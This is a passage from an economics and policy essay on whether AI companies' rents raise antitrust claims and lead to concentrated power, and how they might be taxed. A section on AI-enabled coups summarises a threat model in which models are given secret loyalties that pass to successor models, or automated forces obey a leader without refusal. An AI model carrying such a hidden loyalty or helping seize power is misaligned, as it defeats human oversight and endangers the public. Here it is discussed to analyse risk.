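| Cloud capacity | Yes, with capital and time | Few, at the right price | Only by displacing other customers |
| Search and usage records | Only with many users | Rivals | Yes, if privacy allows |
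| Model weights | Yes, by several developers | Nearly everyone, if the model is closed | Easy to copy, impossible to take back |
| Paid access to a model | Yes, by several developers | Some rivals and risky users | Yes, with monitoring |

The assets hardest to duplicate belong to companies with little reason to refuse anyone. ASML makes no chips and TSMC sells none of its own design, so neither gains by driving a customer out of business. A chip designer that can't get enough wafers is waiting behind other customers, whereas AT&T had a reason to refuse MCI because it wanted MCI's customers. ASML does turn away Chinese chipmakers, but export controls require it to, and no court would order it to violate those controls.

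Nvidia sells to some of its competitors, including Google and Amazon. Its rivals would gain more from access to CUDA, its programming platform. AMD might argue, as Microsoft's rivals once did, that it can't compete without information about how the dominant software works. But Google trains frontier models on TPUs without CUDA, and Anthropic uses three kinds of chip, so it is hard to call CUDA indispensable.

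Nvidia would be more legally vulnerable if it attached conditions to its sales. A report by the US Department of Justice separates outright refusals to sell from refusals that depend on the customer's behaviour, because the two raise very different concerns. If Nvidia sold scarce chips only to cloud companies that stopped buying AMD's, a court could rule that condition illegal without deciding whether anyone had a right to the chips.

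Cloud capacity does not qualify as an essential facility, mainly because so many companies supply it. Google owned the largest share of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, but that was only about a quarter. Even direct competitors rent capacity to each other. SpaceX, which owns xAI, rents to Anthropic. *The Warring States Period*, an investor's blog post, reports that SpaceX also charges Alphabet, Google's parent company, $920 million a month. A commenter on the post calculates that this is about four times the price of an ordinary five-year contract. If that is right, Alphabet is paying a high price, but SpaceX has not refused it access.

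The feasibility element is also hard to meet during a shortage. Mediaprint argued in Bronner that serving every publisher would overload its delivery network, and a cloud company with 100,000 chips could make the same defence if it had leased them all out. An order to give 10,000 to a rival would take them from existing customers, changing who receives the scarcity rent without adding any compute.

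Terminal Railroad would be a better precedent if several leading developers jointly owned data centres, or together reserved most of a chipmaker's output, and then shut out newcomers. American courts judge agreements among competitors more strictly than one company's refusal to deal with a rival, and Trinko did not change that.

### Data and the orders to share search records

Most training data fails the second of MCI's four elements because developers can find substitutes. The legal headnotes that Thomson Reuters refused to license to Ross come closer to meeting it, since few companies could write an equally large set. Under IMS Health, though, Ross would have struggled to meet the new-product condition because it wanted to compete directly with Westlaw. Ross also already had the underlying court opinions and could have written its own summaries from them.

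Rivals have no obvious alternative source for a popular chatbot's usage records, and sharing them wouldn't limit the owner's own use. But a rival would have to prove that it can't compete without them, and Anthropic's success in programming with far fewer consumer users than OpenAI is strong evidence against that.

Search records are the only such data that authorities have ordered a company to share. In 2024 the American judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained its search monopoly, largely by paying Apple and others to make it the default search engine. In September 2025 he ordered Google to give qualified competitors part of its search index and some data on how people use its results, but not its advertising data. Mehta was repairing the effects of illegal contracts that had kept users, and therefore data, away from rivals, so he didn't need the essential-facilities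 doctrine. A developer who wants data from a company that has broken no law could make little use of that reasoning.

Both sides have appealed. US authorities want the appeals court to stop Google from sharing advertising revenue with Apple and other partners (MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026)), while Google wants it to throw out the whole verdict (MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026)). The two sides jointly asked for a hearing as soon as 9 December 2026, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*. They also still disagree about what the existing order requires, and Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes* reports Google's complaint that enforcers are demanding measures the judge never intended.

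The EU reached a similar result by legislation. Its Digital Markets Act (DMA) imposes a fixed list of duties on the largest platforms, which it calls gatekeepers, including a duty to share search data on fair terms. Regulators don't have to prove that the data is indispensable. In July 2026 the Commission specified how Google must share this data with rival search engines and with chatbots that have a search function (Southern (2026), in *Google Must Share Anonymized Search Data With Rivals*). OpenAI could therefore benefit along with much smaller companies. Google has appealed, arguing that the rules would expose people's private searches "without sufficient anonymization" (Schwartz (2026), in *Google Appeals European Commission's DMA Requirement To Share Search History Data*).

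The privacy risk is real, although Google also has a commercial reason to raise it. In 2006 AOL published searches under numbers instead of names, and reporters soon identified one woman from her searches. A common safeguard is to release only searches that many people have made. Google's earlier European dataset left out any query that fewer than 30 signed-in users had entered over 13 months. DuckDuckGo, a rival search engine, said this removed about 99% of distinct queries, including the rare ones on which small search engines most need help. A strict threshold can therefore make the dataset nearly useless, but loosening it can reveal who searched for a rare disease in a small town.

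Even a generous dataset would improve a chatbot's search function more than the model behind it. Records of clicks show which page answered a question, but they teach a model little about programming or mathematics.

### Model weights and access to models

A closed model's weights would be the most valuable thing a rival could demand, but the legal claim to them is currently weak. The Warring States Period counts ten developers operating at scale, of which five are American, four are Chinese and one, Mistral, is French. Not all of them match the leaders, but several have built comparable models, and the test in Bronner is whether a rival of the owner's size could do so. Open-weight models that trail by less than a year make indispensability even harder to prove. A rival that wanted the weights only to sell a similar chatbot would also fail the new-product condition in IMS Health. A company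 planning something new, such as a model for a neglected language, could adapt an open-weight model instead.

The answer could change if one developer came to dominate the market. If that developer were years ahead and no other company could catch up at a realistic cost, its model would meet the duplication tests about as well as the bridges at St. Louis did.

A claim to buy access through the developer's ordinary interface is more likely to succeed, at least in Europe. Developers build these interfaces for other companies to use, so they resemble Android Auto. A dominant developer that sold its model to everyone except the makers of competing coding tools would need a good reason for excluding them.

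Anthropic provided two test cases in 2025. In June it gave Windsurf, a maker of coding tools, a few days' notice before cutting most of its direct access to Claude. OpenAI was reportedly about to buy Windsurf, and an Anthropic founder said it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI. The takeover fell through, and Windsurf got its access back after another company bought it. In August Anthropic cut off OpenAI for breaking terms that forbid customers to use Claude to build competing models, though Anthropic promised to keep allowing safety tests.

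These episodes resemble Aspen Skiing in that Anthropic stopped selling to paying customers. But Aspen's owner was a monopolist, while Anthropic competed with OpenAI, Google and others. Windsurf could offer its users other models, and OpenAI had its own. Anthropic could also cite distillation as a reason for refusing, since a competitor may train its own model on the answers it buys.

The restrictions in 2026 mostly affected customers. In April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which was so good at finding software flaws that the company offered it only to selected organisations for defensive work. Google, Microsoft and Amazon, some of Anthropic's strongest competitors, got early access, while ordinary customers did not. Security firms outside the group had the best grounds for complaint, because their rivals CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks were in it. The excluded firms would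 have had to show that Anthropic was dominant and had no good reason to limit access, which would be difficult while it was trying to get flaws fixed before attackers found them.

The Warring States Period also describes the "launch, ban, and subsequent relaunch" of Anthropic's Fable models. It gives no cause for the ban but concludes that customers now know they can lose a model with little notice. Access returned, and Anthropic released a newer version, Fable 5.2, in November. The essential-facilities tests would have done little to help those customers. A company that withdraws a model on a government's orders has a lawful reason, and one that withdraws it from everybody hasn't singled out a rival. Customers can better protect themselves by getting notice periods in their contracts and keeping a second model ready.

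### AI assistants on WhatsApp and Android

The strongest current claim is for access to a channel for reaching users. On 15 October 2025 Meta banned general-purpose AI assistants from WhatsApp's interface for businesses, leaving its own Meta AI as the only one on the service. The European Commission opened an investigation in December. In March 2026 Meta let rivals back in for a fee, which the Commission concluded had the same effect as the ban. On 9 June it ordered Meta to restore free access within five working days, on the terms that applied before the ban (European Commission, 2026, *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp*). The order lasts until the investigation ends or until June 2029, according to *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots* (Chan, 2026).

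This is an interim measure, so the Commission had to show only an apparent infringement and an urgent risk of serious, irreparable harm. It feared that by the time it reached a final decision, Meta AI would have gained users and data that rivals could never win back. Hausfeld's *Reaching tipping point* counts only one other such order since the current rules took effect in 2004, against the chipmaker Broadcom in 2019. Italy's competition authority has taken similar action against Meta. Wolters Kluwer's *The Italian Competition Authority Imposes Interim Measures* links the grounds for that action to the Android Auto judgment.

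Meta calls the order "regulatory overreach" and objects that OpenAI and some of the world's largest companies can now use for free a product that many European businesses pay for (The Straits Times, *EU orders Meta to open WhatsApp to rival AI chatbots for free*, 2026). Meta appealed in August (Ferrari and Hirst, *Meta appeals EU interim antitrust order targeting WhatsApp*, 2026). In October the Commission published its full decision, rejecting Meta's arguments that rivals didn't need WhatsApp and that technical pressures justified the ban (MLex, *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*). The appeal and the main investigation are still pending.

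Steptoe's *Must Meta Open WhatsApp to Competing AI Assistants* predicts that the final decision will depend on whether WhatsApp is indispensable to rival assistants or merely attractive. Under that test, Meta should win, since ChatGPT became popular without WhatsApp. But the Android Auto judgment removed the indispensability requirement for platforms open to outsiders, and Steptoe also notes that an abuse is easier to establish when a company withdraws access it once gave. Meta might reply that it built the interface for shops and airlines, not chatbots. Google had likewise built Android Auto only for media and messaging apps, and the court still expected it to accommodate a new category of app unless it had a good reason not to. The Commission therefore seems to have the better legal argument.

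Its case for urgency is weaker. The Commission imposed interim measures on IMS Health in 2001, but according to Steptoe, a court suspended them within months because the legal basis was doubtful and the harm was reversible. Judges could decide that a few years without WhatsApp would not permanently damage companies as well financed as OpenAI, though smaller developers of assistants could make a stronger claim of lasting harm.

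For phones, the Commission used the DMA. On 16 July 2026 it ordered Google to give competing assistants the same access to Android features as its own Gemini, mostly by August 2027. Google has appealed this too, saying the order would weaken Android's security. The DMA would have been less useful against WhatsApp, because its duty on messaging services covers rival messaging services, not AI assistants.

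### Investment, prices and dangerous abilities

In Trinko, the Supreme Court worried mainly that forced sharing discourages investment, both by the owner and by rivals who might otherwise build their own facilities. This effect could be large for AI models. In the earlier example, the developer of a $5 billion model made a profit if the model's earnings halved every twelve months and a loss if they halved every six. An order that let competitors train on the model's answers could shorten the halving time from twelve months to six, and a developer expecting such an order would not build the model.

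The objection about incentives has less force for search records, which Google collects while running an advertising-funded business. Google would hardly stop recording clicks because it had to share them. The EU court held similarly in Android Auto that the need to preserve incentives doesn't excuse a refusal when the owner built its platform for others to use. However, companies may conclude from this that it's safer to keep a new platform closed. Meta could defend itself more easily now if it had always charged chatbot providers, and would face almost no case if it had never opened the interface to outsiders.

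The Bell telephone company's 1956 antitrust settlement, which required it to license all its existing patents free of charge, provides some evidence about forced licensing. Watzinger, Fackler, Nagler and colleagues (2020), in *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*, found that other companies then built more on Bell's inventions, but only outside telecommunications, where Bell could not shut them out by other means. The settlement covered inventions Bell had already made, so it is better evidence of the benefits of sharing than of the effect on companies that expect to have to share in future.

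An order to share must also set a price, or the owner can charge so much that nobody buys. Suppose a dominant developer sells a coding tool for $10 a task. Running the model costs $2, running the rest of the tool costs $3, and the remaining $5 covers development and rent. A rival toolmaker asks for access to the model.

| Access price per task | What happens | Who gets the $5 |
|---|---|---|
| $2, the running cost | Competition pushes the tool's price towards $5 | Users, and the developer can't repay its development costs |
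| $6, if development costs $4 a task | The tool's price falls towards $9 | The developer keeps $4 and users gain $1 |
| $7, running cost plus the developer's lost margin | Only toolmakers with costs below $3 can enter | The developer keeps all of it |

The economists William Baumol and Robert Willig proposed the rule in the last row, which lets in more efficient rivals without reducing the owner's profit, but also leaves the whole rent in place. A regulator who wants to remove only the rent must set the $6 price, which requires knowing how much of the development cost each task should cover. Different answers put Anthropic's rent in the third quarter of 2026 anywhere from 5% to 30% of revenue. In Android Auto, the EU court listed the relevant considerations, including the actual cost of the work and the owner's right to an appropriate benefit, but gave no formula. The Commission avoided the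 calculation for WhatsApp by going back to the old price of zero.

Forced sharing could also spread dangerous abilities. An owner that sells access through an interface can monitor customers, refuse harmful requests and close accounts. Once it hands over the weights, the recipient can remove the safeguards, and a thief or careless employee can copy the file. A court can't undo the sharing by ordering the recipient to return the weights.

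A dominant developer may nevertheless find it hard to use danger as a defence in Europe. Android Auto allows for risks to the platform's security, a narrower matter than the risk that somebody will use a model to attack a hospital. In a 1991 case, the toolmaker Hilti said it had obstructed sales of other companies' nails because they were unsafe in its nail guns. The court replied that it wasn't a dominant company's job to act on its own initiative to eliminate products it considered dangerous, when public authorities existed to enforce safety laws. A developer could argue that its own case is different, because Hilti was objecting to other companies' products, not withholding its own. But the developer's defence would be much stronger if a law or a regulator's finding supported the restriction.

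### Milder duties

A non-discrimination rule would let an owner choose its general terms as long as it offered comparable customers the same ones. A large cloud company could no longer give its affiliated developer new chips six months before everyone else. The rule is easiest to check for delivery dates, technical features and published prices. It has less effect on what an integrated company charges itself. Under the assumptions used earlier, Google spends about $38 on compute that an outside developer buys for $58. Google could also charge itself $58, but that would only move the $20 difference from one of its divisions to another. The rule also doesn't reduce a rent that the owner collects equally from everyone.

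Portability gives customers the right to take their data elsewhere. The EU's Data Act requires cloud companies to help customers switch and is due to ban switching charges from January 2027. For chatbots, the most useful right might cover stored conversations and preferences. The Warring States Period argues that ChatGPT's memory of its users helps to keep them. Exporting those memories as a text file costs little and doesn't reveal how the model works. A business that has paid to adapt a closed model faces a harder problem, because the adjustments are useless without the original weights. It can take its training examples to another developer but has to pay for the adaptation again.

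Interoperability duties require separate products to work together. Language models already exchange plain text with other software, so a duty to make their interfaces compatible would add little. Such duties matter more on phones, where an assistant may need to read the screen, respond to a spoken command or send a message. The Commission has already ordered Apple to open features such as AirDrop to other companies' headsets and watches (Eubelius' *Shaping interoperability* (2025)). Giving assistants similar access is a greater security risk, because an assistant that can read messages and make purchases can do a lot of damage if someone tricks it. Regulators could limit that risk by requiring every assistant, including the phone maker's own, to pass the same security tests.

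## Whether rents turn into power

Whether AI rents lead to power concentration depends on which kinds of power money can buy. A company can earn large rents without gaining a say over governments, armies or even its customers, and some kinds of power may not require much money.

### Four kinds of power

A company has market power if it can keep its price above the competitive level without losing too many customers. Political influence is the ability to change what governments do, for example through donations, lobbying or expertise. Control over use means deciding who may use a system and for what. Coercive power is the ability to make people obey by force or the threat of it.

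| Kind of power | What it depends on | Who has a lot of it now | Does it need rents? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market power | Few substitutes, slow entry | Nvidia, ASML | No, it is a source of them |
| Political influence | Money, expertise, jobs, public support | Large technology companies and their investors | They help, but other money works too |
| Control over use | Holding the weights or the compute | Frontier developers, cloud providers, governments | No |
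| Coercive power | People or machines that will use force on command | States | No, though someone has to pay |

Memory makers show that a company can capture large rents without gaining much power from them. SK Hynix keeps 80% of its revenue as operating profit, but it can't see what customers do with its chips, and its bargaining power will shrink when the shortage ends. SK and Samsung have political influence in South Korea, where presidents pardoned the convicted heads of SK in 2015 and Samsung in 2022. But they gained that influence over decades as large employers and exporters, well before the AI boom.

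Anthropic is almost the opposite case. Its profits are thin, and share-based pay and donations turned them into a small operating loss in the third quarter of 2026. Yet that spring it had decided which organisations could use Claude Mythos Preview. Korinek and Vipra describe an earlier example, in which OpenAI let Duolingo, Stripe and Morgan Stanley use GPT-4 before their competitors could. They warn that anyone shut out of such models may be at a great economic disadvantage. The size of that disadvantage depends on how much better the withheld model is than the best available alternative, not on the developer's profits. Thin profits do indirectly limit the power to withhold models, because a developer that needs cash can't turn away many customers.

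### The argument in five premises

Korinek and Vipra also consider a future model that can do any cognitive work. The market for such models would be the entire economy, and they think concentration in it would probably give the companies in control unprecedented social and political power. They call the scenario speculative and don't explain in detail how sales would become power. A fuller version of the argument needs five premises:

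1. AI rents will be large.
2. Few people will receive them.
3. The rents will last.
4. The recipients can convert them into political or coercive power.
5. Existing checks won't stop them.

If each of the five premises had a 70% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance of all five being true would be about 17%. That would be alarming for an outcome that may be hard to reverse, though it would not be the most likely future. The total risk of power concentration would be higher, since a group could also gain power without rents.

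The best evidence that rents will be large is that some, above all Nvidia's, already are. Korinek and Vipra cite projections by banks and consultancies that AI may underpin 7% to 10% of world output within a decade. If a tenth of that were rent, it would be up to 1% of world output, not far below oil rents in an ordinary year. The main objection is that users may get most of the value through lower prices. Frontier developers as a group have probably earned no rent so far.

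Ownership of the leading companies is unequal. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that each of Anthropic's seven founders has about 240 million shares, worth some $20 billion at the offering price. But employees, pension funds and other public investors also own shares in AI companies, and suppliers with conflicting interests divide the rents among themselves. The premise that few people will benefit is therefore more convincing for control of the companies than for income from them.

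The premise that the rents will last looks like the weakest at present, since a model's lead lasts months and memory-chip booms have always ended. However, temporary rents can pay for lasting advantages. An industry that spent the profits from five good years on getting a favourable law might keep that law long after the profits had gone.

### What AI money bought in the 2026 elections

The American elections of November 2026 were the first large test of whether AI money buys political influence. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that AI super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on campaigns if they act independently of the candidates, spent $79 million across 68 seats in Congress. Two networks spent most of it. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a national law that overrides state laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and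 Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna are also among its biggest donors. Its opponent, Public First, wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei gave Public First $1 million. Anthropic also gave millions to a linked non-profit, on condition that it didn't spend the money on elections.

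The biggest fight between Leading the Future and Public First was over Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's AI safety law who was running in a Democratic primary for Congress. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million to oppose him, and Public First spent about $15 million to support him. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety.

After the primaries, both networks avoided close races. Sledge found that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October. Leading the Future mostly backed candidates in safe seats. It did risk $4.8 million on Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina, but she lost to a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline". The same day, voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures. Democrats won control of Congress, and *How AI Backlash Shaped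 the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) credits anger about data centres with some of their victories.

The industry's support may even have hurt some candidates. Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) counted 136 races for Congress or governor in which Democrats ran ads about holding technology companies to account. At least one of the ads attacked a Republican for having an AI super PAC's support. Tech Oversight campaigns against big technology companies and wants Democrats to keep using this message, so it has a reason to exaggerate how well the message worked. But even Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

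The cryptocurrency industry, whose methods the AI networks copied, had a similar year in 2026. Its main super PAC had taken credit for removing the Ohio senator Sherrod Brown in 2024, but he won in 2026 even though the industry spent $64 million to stop him from returning. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, calculates that the two industries together spent $250 million, and that most of their spending on competitive races went to losing candidates. This is partly because Democrats did well that year, so the same money might achieve more in another year.

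Election results also don't show all the effects of political money. White notes that much of the crypto groups' leverage comes from legislators' fear of them. A legislator who fears an $8 million campaign may never propose a bill, and nobody can count unproposed bills. That fear has probably weakened since November. Secrecy can also protect donors from a backlash. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarises Sledge's findings, reports that the network routed more than $30 million through new Delaware companies, and that a watchdog group alleges this broke disclosure rules.

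This political spending hardly required rents. Anthropic takes in $79 million of revenue about every ten hours, and even the lowest estimate of its rent for one quarter is ten times that amount. Andreessen and Horowitz made much of their money on earlier technologies. Brockman's fortune presumably consists mostly of OpenAI shares, which are valuable because investors expect future profits. Expected rents can thus pay for political influence before a company has earned any rents.

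### Anthropic's draft bill

Companies can also influence the law by helping to write it. Regulatory capture occurs when an industry gains control of the rules that should restrain it. Critics saw an attempt at this in October 2026, after Politico published a confidential AI safety bill that Anthropic was circulating in Congress.

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) describes a draft bill from Anthropic that would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and report any such risk within 72 hours. Developers could pay the evaluators,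 provided the payment didn't depend on the results. BagheeraAltered's *Anthropic wrote its own AI safety bill* (2026) adds that only a federal judge could halt a model, and that the bill would override some state laws on disclosure and incident reporting.

Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, calls Anthropic's draft bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bill by Representatives Obernolte and Trahan. He argues that the draft might make dangerous releases harder to prevent than they are now, and that passing it could block stronger rules later. He thinks Anthropic's business interests outweighed its concern for safety.

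Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that Anthropic defended the policies as sensible but promised to revise the draft. Its head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said that policymakers had wanted to see the company's published proposals written as a bill, and that the draft didn't include everything Anthropic wants in law. In December, Amodei said he hadn't read the text and that its wording on state laws was too broad, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text*. Mowshowitz replies in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (2026) that people understand a circulated bill as a request, so a weak one becomes the starting point for negotiations.

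Anthropic had a strong financial reason to want a high threshold, whatever its motives were. If a model's monthly earnings halve every six months because rivals keep improving, delaying its release by three months costs about 29% of its lifetime earnings, or about $1.3 billion for a model that would have earned $4.3 billion. Short-lived rents can give a developer more reason to oppose delays than lasting rents would.

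Still, the draft is better evidence of access than of capture. Congress had a stronger bill in front of it, the text leaked, and the company retreated within days. If some congressional offices asked for the draft, as Anthropic says, it was probably because they lacked the expertise to write one, and a developer with no profits could have offered the same help.

### Who controls Anthropic and OpenAI

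Anthropic's shares separate income from control almost completely. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes five classes.

| Class | Main holders | Share of profits? | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders | Yes | One per share, at most 49.9% in total |
| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | Yes | None, unless the law requires them |
| F (a single share) | The seven founders, through a joint company | No | 50.1% on general matters |
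| T | Long-Term Benefit Trust | No | Elects and removes a majority of directors |
| E | Employees other than the founders | No | Certain limited matters |

The founders own about a tenth of the company and have a majority of the general votes. Each has promised to give away 80% of their shares, but Lichtenberg points out that a founder could give away 98% and still have a say over the controlling vote, which comes from the F share. If most founders can't agree on how to use it, the F share's votes are divided in the same proportions as the Class A holders' votes. The F share lapses once the founders' joint company has had fewer than three founders in it for 90 days.

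The Long-Term Benefit Trust is supposed to keep Anthropic to its public mission of developing AI for humanity's long-term benefit. Its trustees have no financial interest in the company. They include Ben Bernanke, a former Federal Reserve chairman, and Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank. Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026) notes that the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy, so they act mainly by choosing directors.

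The trust does more to protect Anthropic from outside investors than from its founders. According to Mowshowitz, the founders and employees can overrule the trust if they act together, and it will run the company only once enough founders have left. He also thinks its purpose is good corporate governance rather than AI safety. Amazon and Google own more of Anthropic than the founders do but have almost no votes, although they can apply pressure in other ways because they supply its compute.

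OpenAI has no equivalent of the founders' share. When it reorganised in October 2025, a non-profit foundation received about 26% of the company and the right to appoint and remove all the company's directors. Microsoft owned about 27%. Formally, the foundation has more control over OpenAI than the trust has over Anthropic, but the foundation and the company had nearly the same board members.

OpenAI's history also shows that formal control can give a board little power in practice. In November 2023, the non-profit board dismissed Altman, who then held no direct stake in the company. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and Altman was back within five days. Many of those employees expected to make money from a planned share sale that the dismissal had put at risk, so the prospect of future rents gave them a reason to side with Altman against the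 board.

Since control of these companies doesn't depend on who receives their profits, a tax on the profits would leave it where it is.

### AI-enabled coups

Voters, journalists and rival companies limited what AI companies could get from politics in 2026. Courts have also restrained the government's power over developers. The US Department of War declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk in a dispute over the company's limits on military use of its models. In August a federal court ruled that this was unlawful retaliation, according to *Anthropic IPO Preview*, an investor-research page. But all of these checks depend on soldiers and officials obeying the law.

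*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought, examines what might happen without that assumption. Anyone who seizes power today needs many people to cooperate, and those people can refuse. In December 2024, for example, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to parliament. Many soldiers held back, and legislators got inside and voted to end martial law within hours. The court that later removed Yoon from office partly credited the reluctance of soldiers and police. Machines that followed the president's orders would not have shown that reluctance.

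Forethought's "AI-Enabled Coups" describes three dangers. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems openly loyal to the leader. Someone involved in building a model could give it a secret loyalty, which it might pass on to later models it helps develop. Or a small group could keep for itself a model far better than anyone else's at hacking, planning or designing weapons.

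None of these dangers requires AI rents. A president can pay for an automated army out of taxes. An engineer needs access to the training process to plant a secret loyalty in a model, but the company doesn't have to be profitable. Rents matter most for the small group with the exclusive model, because that group could spend them on the compute it needs to stay ahead.

A successful coup of this kind would need technology that doesn't exist yet. Armed forces already use drones that can pick out targets, but people still build, launch and repair them. Armies also tend to adopt new systems slowly and buy from several suppliers, which gives others time to notice a hidden loyalty. The argument is strongest for a country that has automated much of its army and civil service using a single developer's models. In such a country, whoever could change the models' instructions might have coercive power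 that the owner of a merely profitable company lacks.

### The intelligence curse and the lessons of oil

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine predict a slower loss of public power in their essay series *The Intelligence Curse* (2025). Governments and companies now have selfish reasons to educate people and keep them healthy, because they depend on people's work and taxes. If AI does most of the work, the revenue will come from whoever owns the AI, and those reasons will weaken. People will also lose the ability to bargain by striking. Drago and Laine compare this to the "resource curse", the tendency of states funded by oil or minerals to neglect their citizens.

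The evidence on oil partly supports them. Michael Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those more reliant on oil exports were less democratic. One explanation is that a government with oil money can keep taxes low and buy support, so citizens have less reason to demand a say. It can also spend more on its security forces. Equatorial Guinea became one of Africa's richest countries per person after companies found oil there in the 1990s, but the same president has ruled since 1979 and most people remain poor.

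Such comparisons can mislead, because a country may have been authoritarian before it found oil. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo therefore followed individual countries over long periods, in some cases back to 1800, and found no general tendency for oil and minerals to make them less democratic. Jørgen Andersen and Ross replied in 2014 that the political harm began only in the 1970s. Foreign companies had kept most of the oil rents until governments nationalised the industry and the rents went to rulers. After that, oil states became much less likely to turn into democracies.

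If Andersen and Ross are right, the political effect of a rent depends on who captures it. AI rents now go mainly to private companies and their shareholders, which looks more like the oil industry before nationalisation than after it. A government would come closer to the resource curse if it owned the AI companies or got most of its revenue from taxing them.

Norway escaped the resource curse. It was already a stable democracy with a capable civil service when oil companies made the first big discovery there in 1969. It put much of the money into a public fund and limited how much of it governments could spend each year. Botswana was far poorer and had been independent for only a year when prospectors found diamonds there in 1967. It has held regular elections ever since, and when the governing party finally lost one in 2024, it gave up power peacefully. In 2006, Halvor Mehlum, Karl Moene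 and Ragnar Torvik found a similar pattern for economic growth, which resources held back in countries with weak institutions but not in those with strong ones.

The United States and most other countries with leading AI companies have more in common with Norway in 1969 than with Equatorial Guinea, though China is an important exception. But even with oil money coming in, Norwegian politicians could not ignore their people, who paid taxes on ordinary jobs, staffed the government and served in the army. If AI replaced nurses, clerks and soldiers, which oil does not, good institutions would have to survive without the state's dependence on its people, which helped to sustain them. No oil state has been in that position, so their history doesn't show whether institutions can survive it.

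No large democracy is close to that point. If Nvidia paid the 21% federal tax rate on a year of operating profit at its latest pace, it would owe about $65 billion, or little more than 1% of what the US government collects. South Korea is more exposed. At a tax rate of 25%, SK Hynix would owe about 83 trillion won on a year of profit at its latest pace, before any credits for building factories. That is more than a fifth of the national taxes South Korea collected in 2025, and Samsung's taxes would add to it. A government that relied on this money for a few years could be in serious trouble when memory prices fell. But it would then depend on its other taxpayers again, which is why the intelligence curse requires AI revenue that lasts.

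## Taxing and sharing the rents

In Ricardo's example, the best land rents for 20 quarters of corn once farmers need all three grades of land. If the government takes 15 quarters in tax, the landlord still earns 5 by letting the land and nothing by leaving it idle, so the land stays in use. The landlord can't pass the tax on to the tenant, who could farm third-grade land for free instead, so the landlord bears all of it.

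A tax on quasi-rent can reduce supply because someone must first decide to build the asset. The model in the earlier example cost $1 billion to train and earned $1.5 billion above its running costs. Its investors needed at least $1.32 billion of those earnings to go ahead. A 40% tax could apply to three different amounts.

| What the 40% tax applies to | Tax | Left for investors | Does the developer train the model? |
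|---|---|---|---|
| All earnings above running costs ($1.5bn) | $0.60bn | $0.90bn | No |
| Accounting profit ($0.5bn) | $0.20bn | $1.30bn | No, by a small margin |
| Profit above a normal return ($0.18bn) | $0.07bn | $1.43bn | Yes |

A developer would keep selling a finished model even if one of these taxes were imposed without warning. This tempts governments to tax finished models heavily, and developers who expect that will train fewer models. In *Public finance in the age of AI*, Korinek and Lockwood (2026) find that a surprise tax on existing capital would do less harm than a continuing tax on normal returns. They still consider it impractical, partly because investors would fear expropriation.

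### Taxing chipmakers, clouds and developers

In the earlier breakdown of $100 spent on Anthropic's models, Nvidia's rent was about $16 and the cloud provider's was zero. Nvidia could therefore pay a high tax on its excess profit and still find it worthwhile to make chips. Memory makers currently could too, if they were able to deduct their losses from bad years.

The cloud provider in that example received $58 and had $50 left after running costs, just enough to justify investing $33. A 10% tax on its revenue would cut the investment it could justify to about $29, so providers would build less until customers paid more. Korinek and Lockwood likewise argue that taxing the owners of compute discourages investment, while taxing the rents of companies that produce it does not.

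Developers are the hardest to tax well. Estimates of Anthropic's rent in the third quarter of 2026 ranged from $0.8 billion to $5.2 billion. A 40% tax would take $0.3 billion under the lowest estimate and $2.1 billion under the highest, but Anthropic had only $1.4 billion left after share-based pay. A tax office that used too high an estimate would take money meant for the next model.

### Taxes on excess profit and on AI use

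With a cash-flow tax, the government doesn't have to estimate a normal return. The developer deducts its whole investment at once but can't deduct interest. If training a model costs $1 billion and the model earns $1.5 billion, a government taxing at 40% in effect pays $0.4 billion of the cost and later takes $0.6 billion of the earnings. The developer puts in 60% of the money and gets 60% of the earnings, so its rate of return doesn't change.

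This works only if the government also pays its share when a model fails. Otherwise the tax gives Google an advantage, because Google can deduct the cost of a failed model from its other profits, while a start-up whose only model fails bears the full cost. Korinek and Lockwood think it is difficult in practice to treat gains and losses equally. Norway comes close with its oil tax, which takes 78% of profits and refunds the tax value of losses, and companies continue to drill there.

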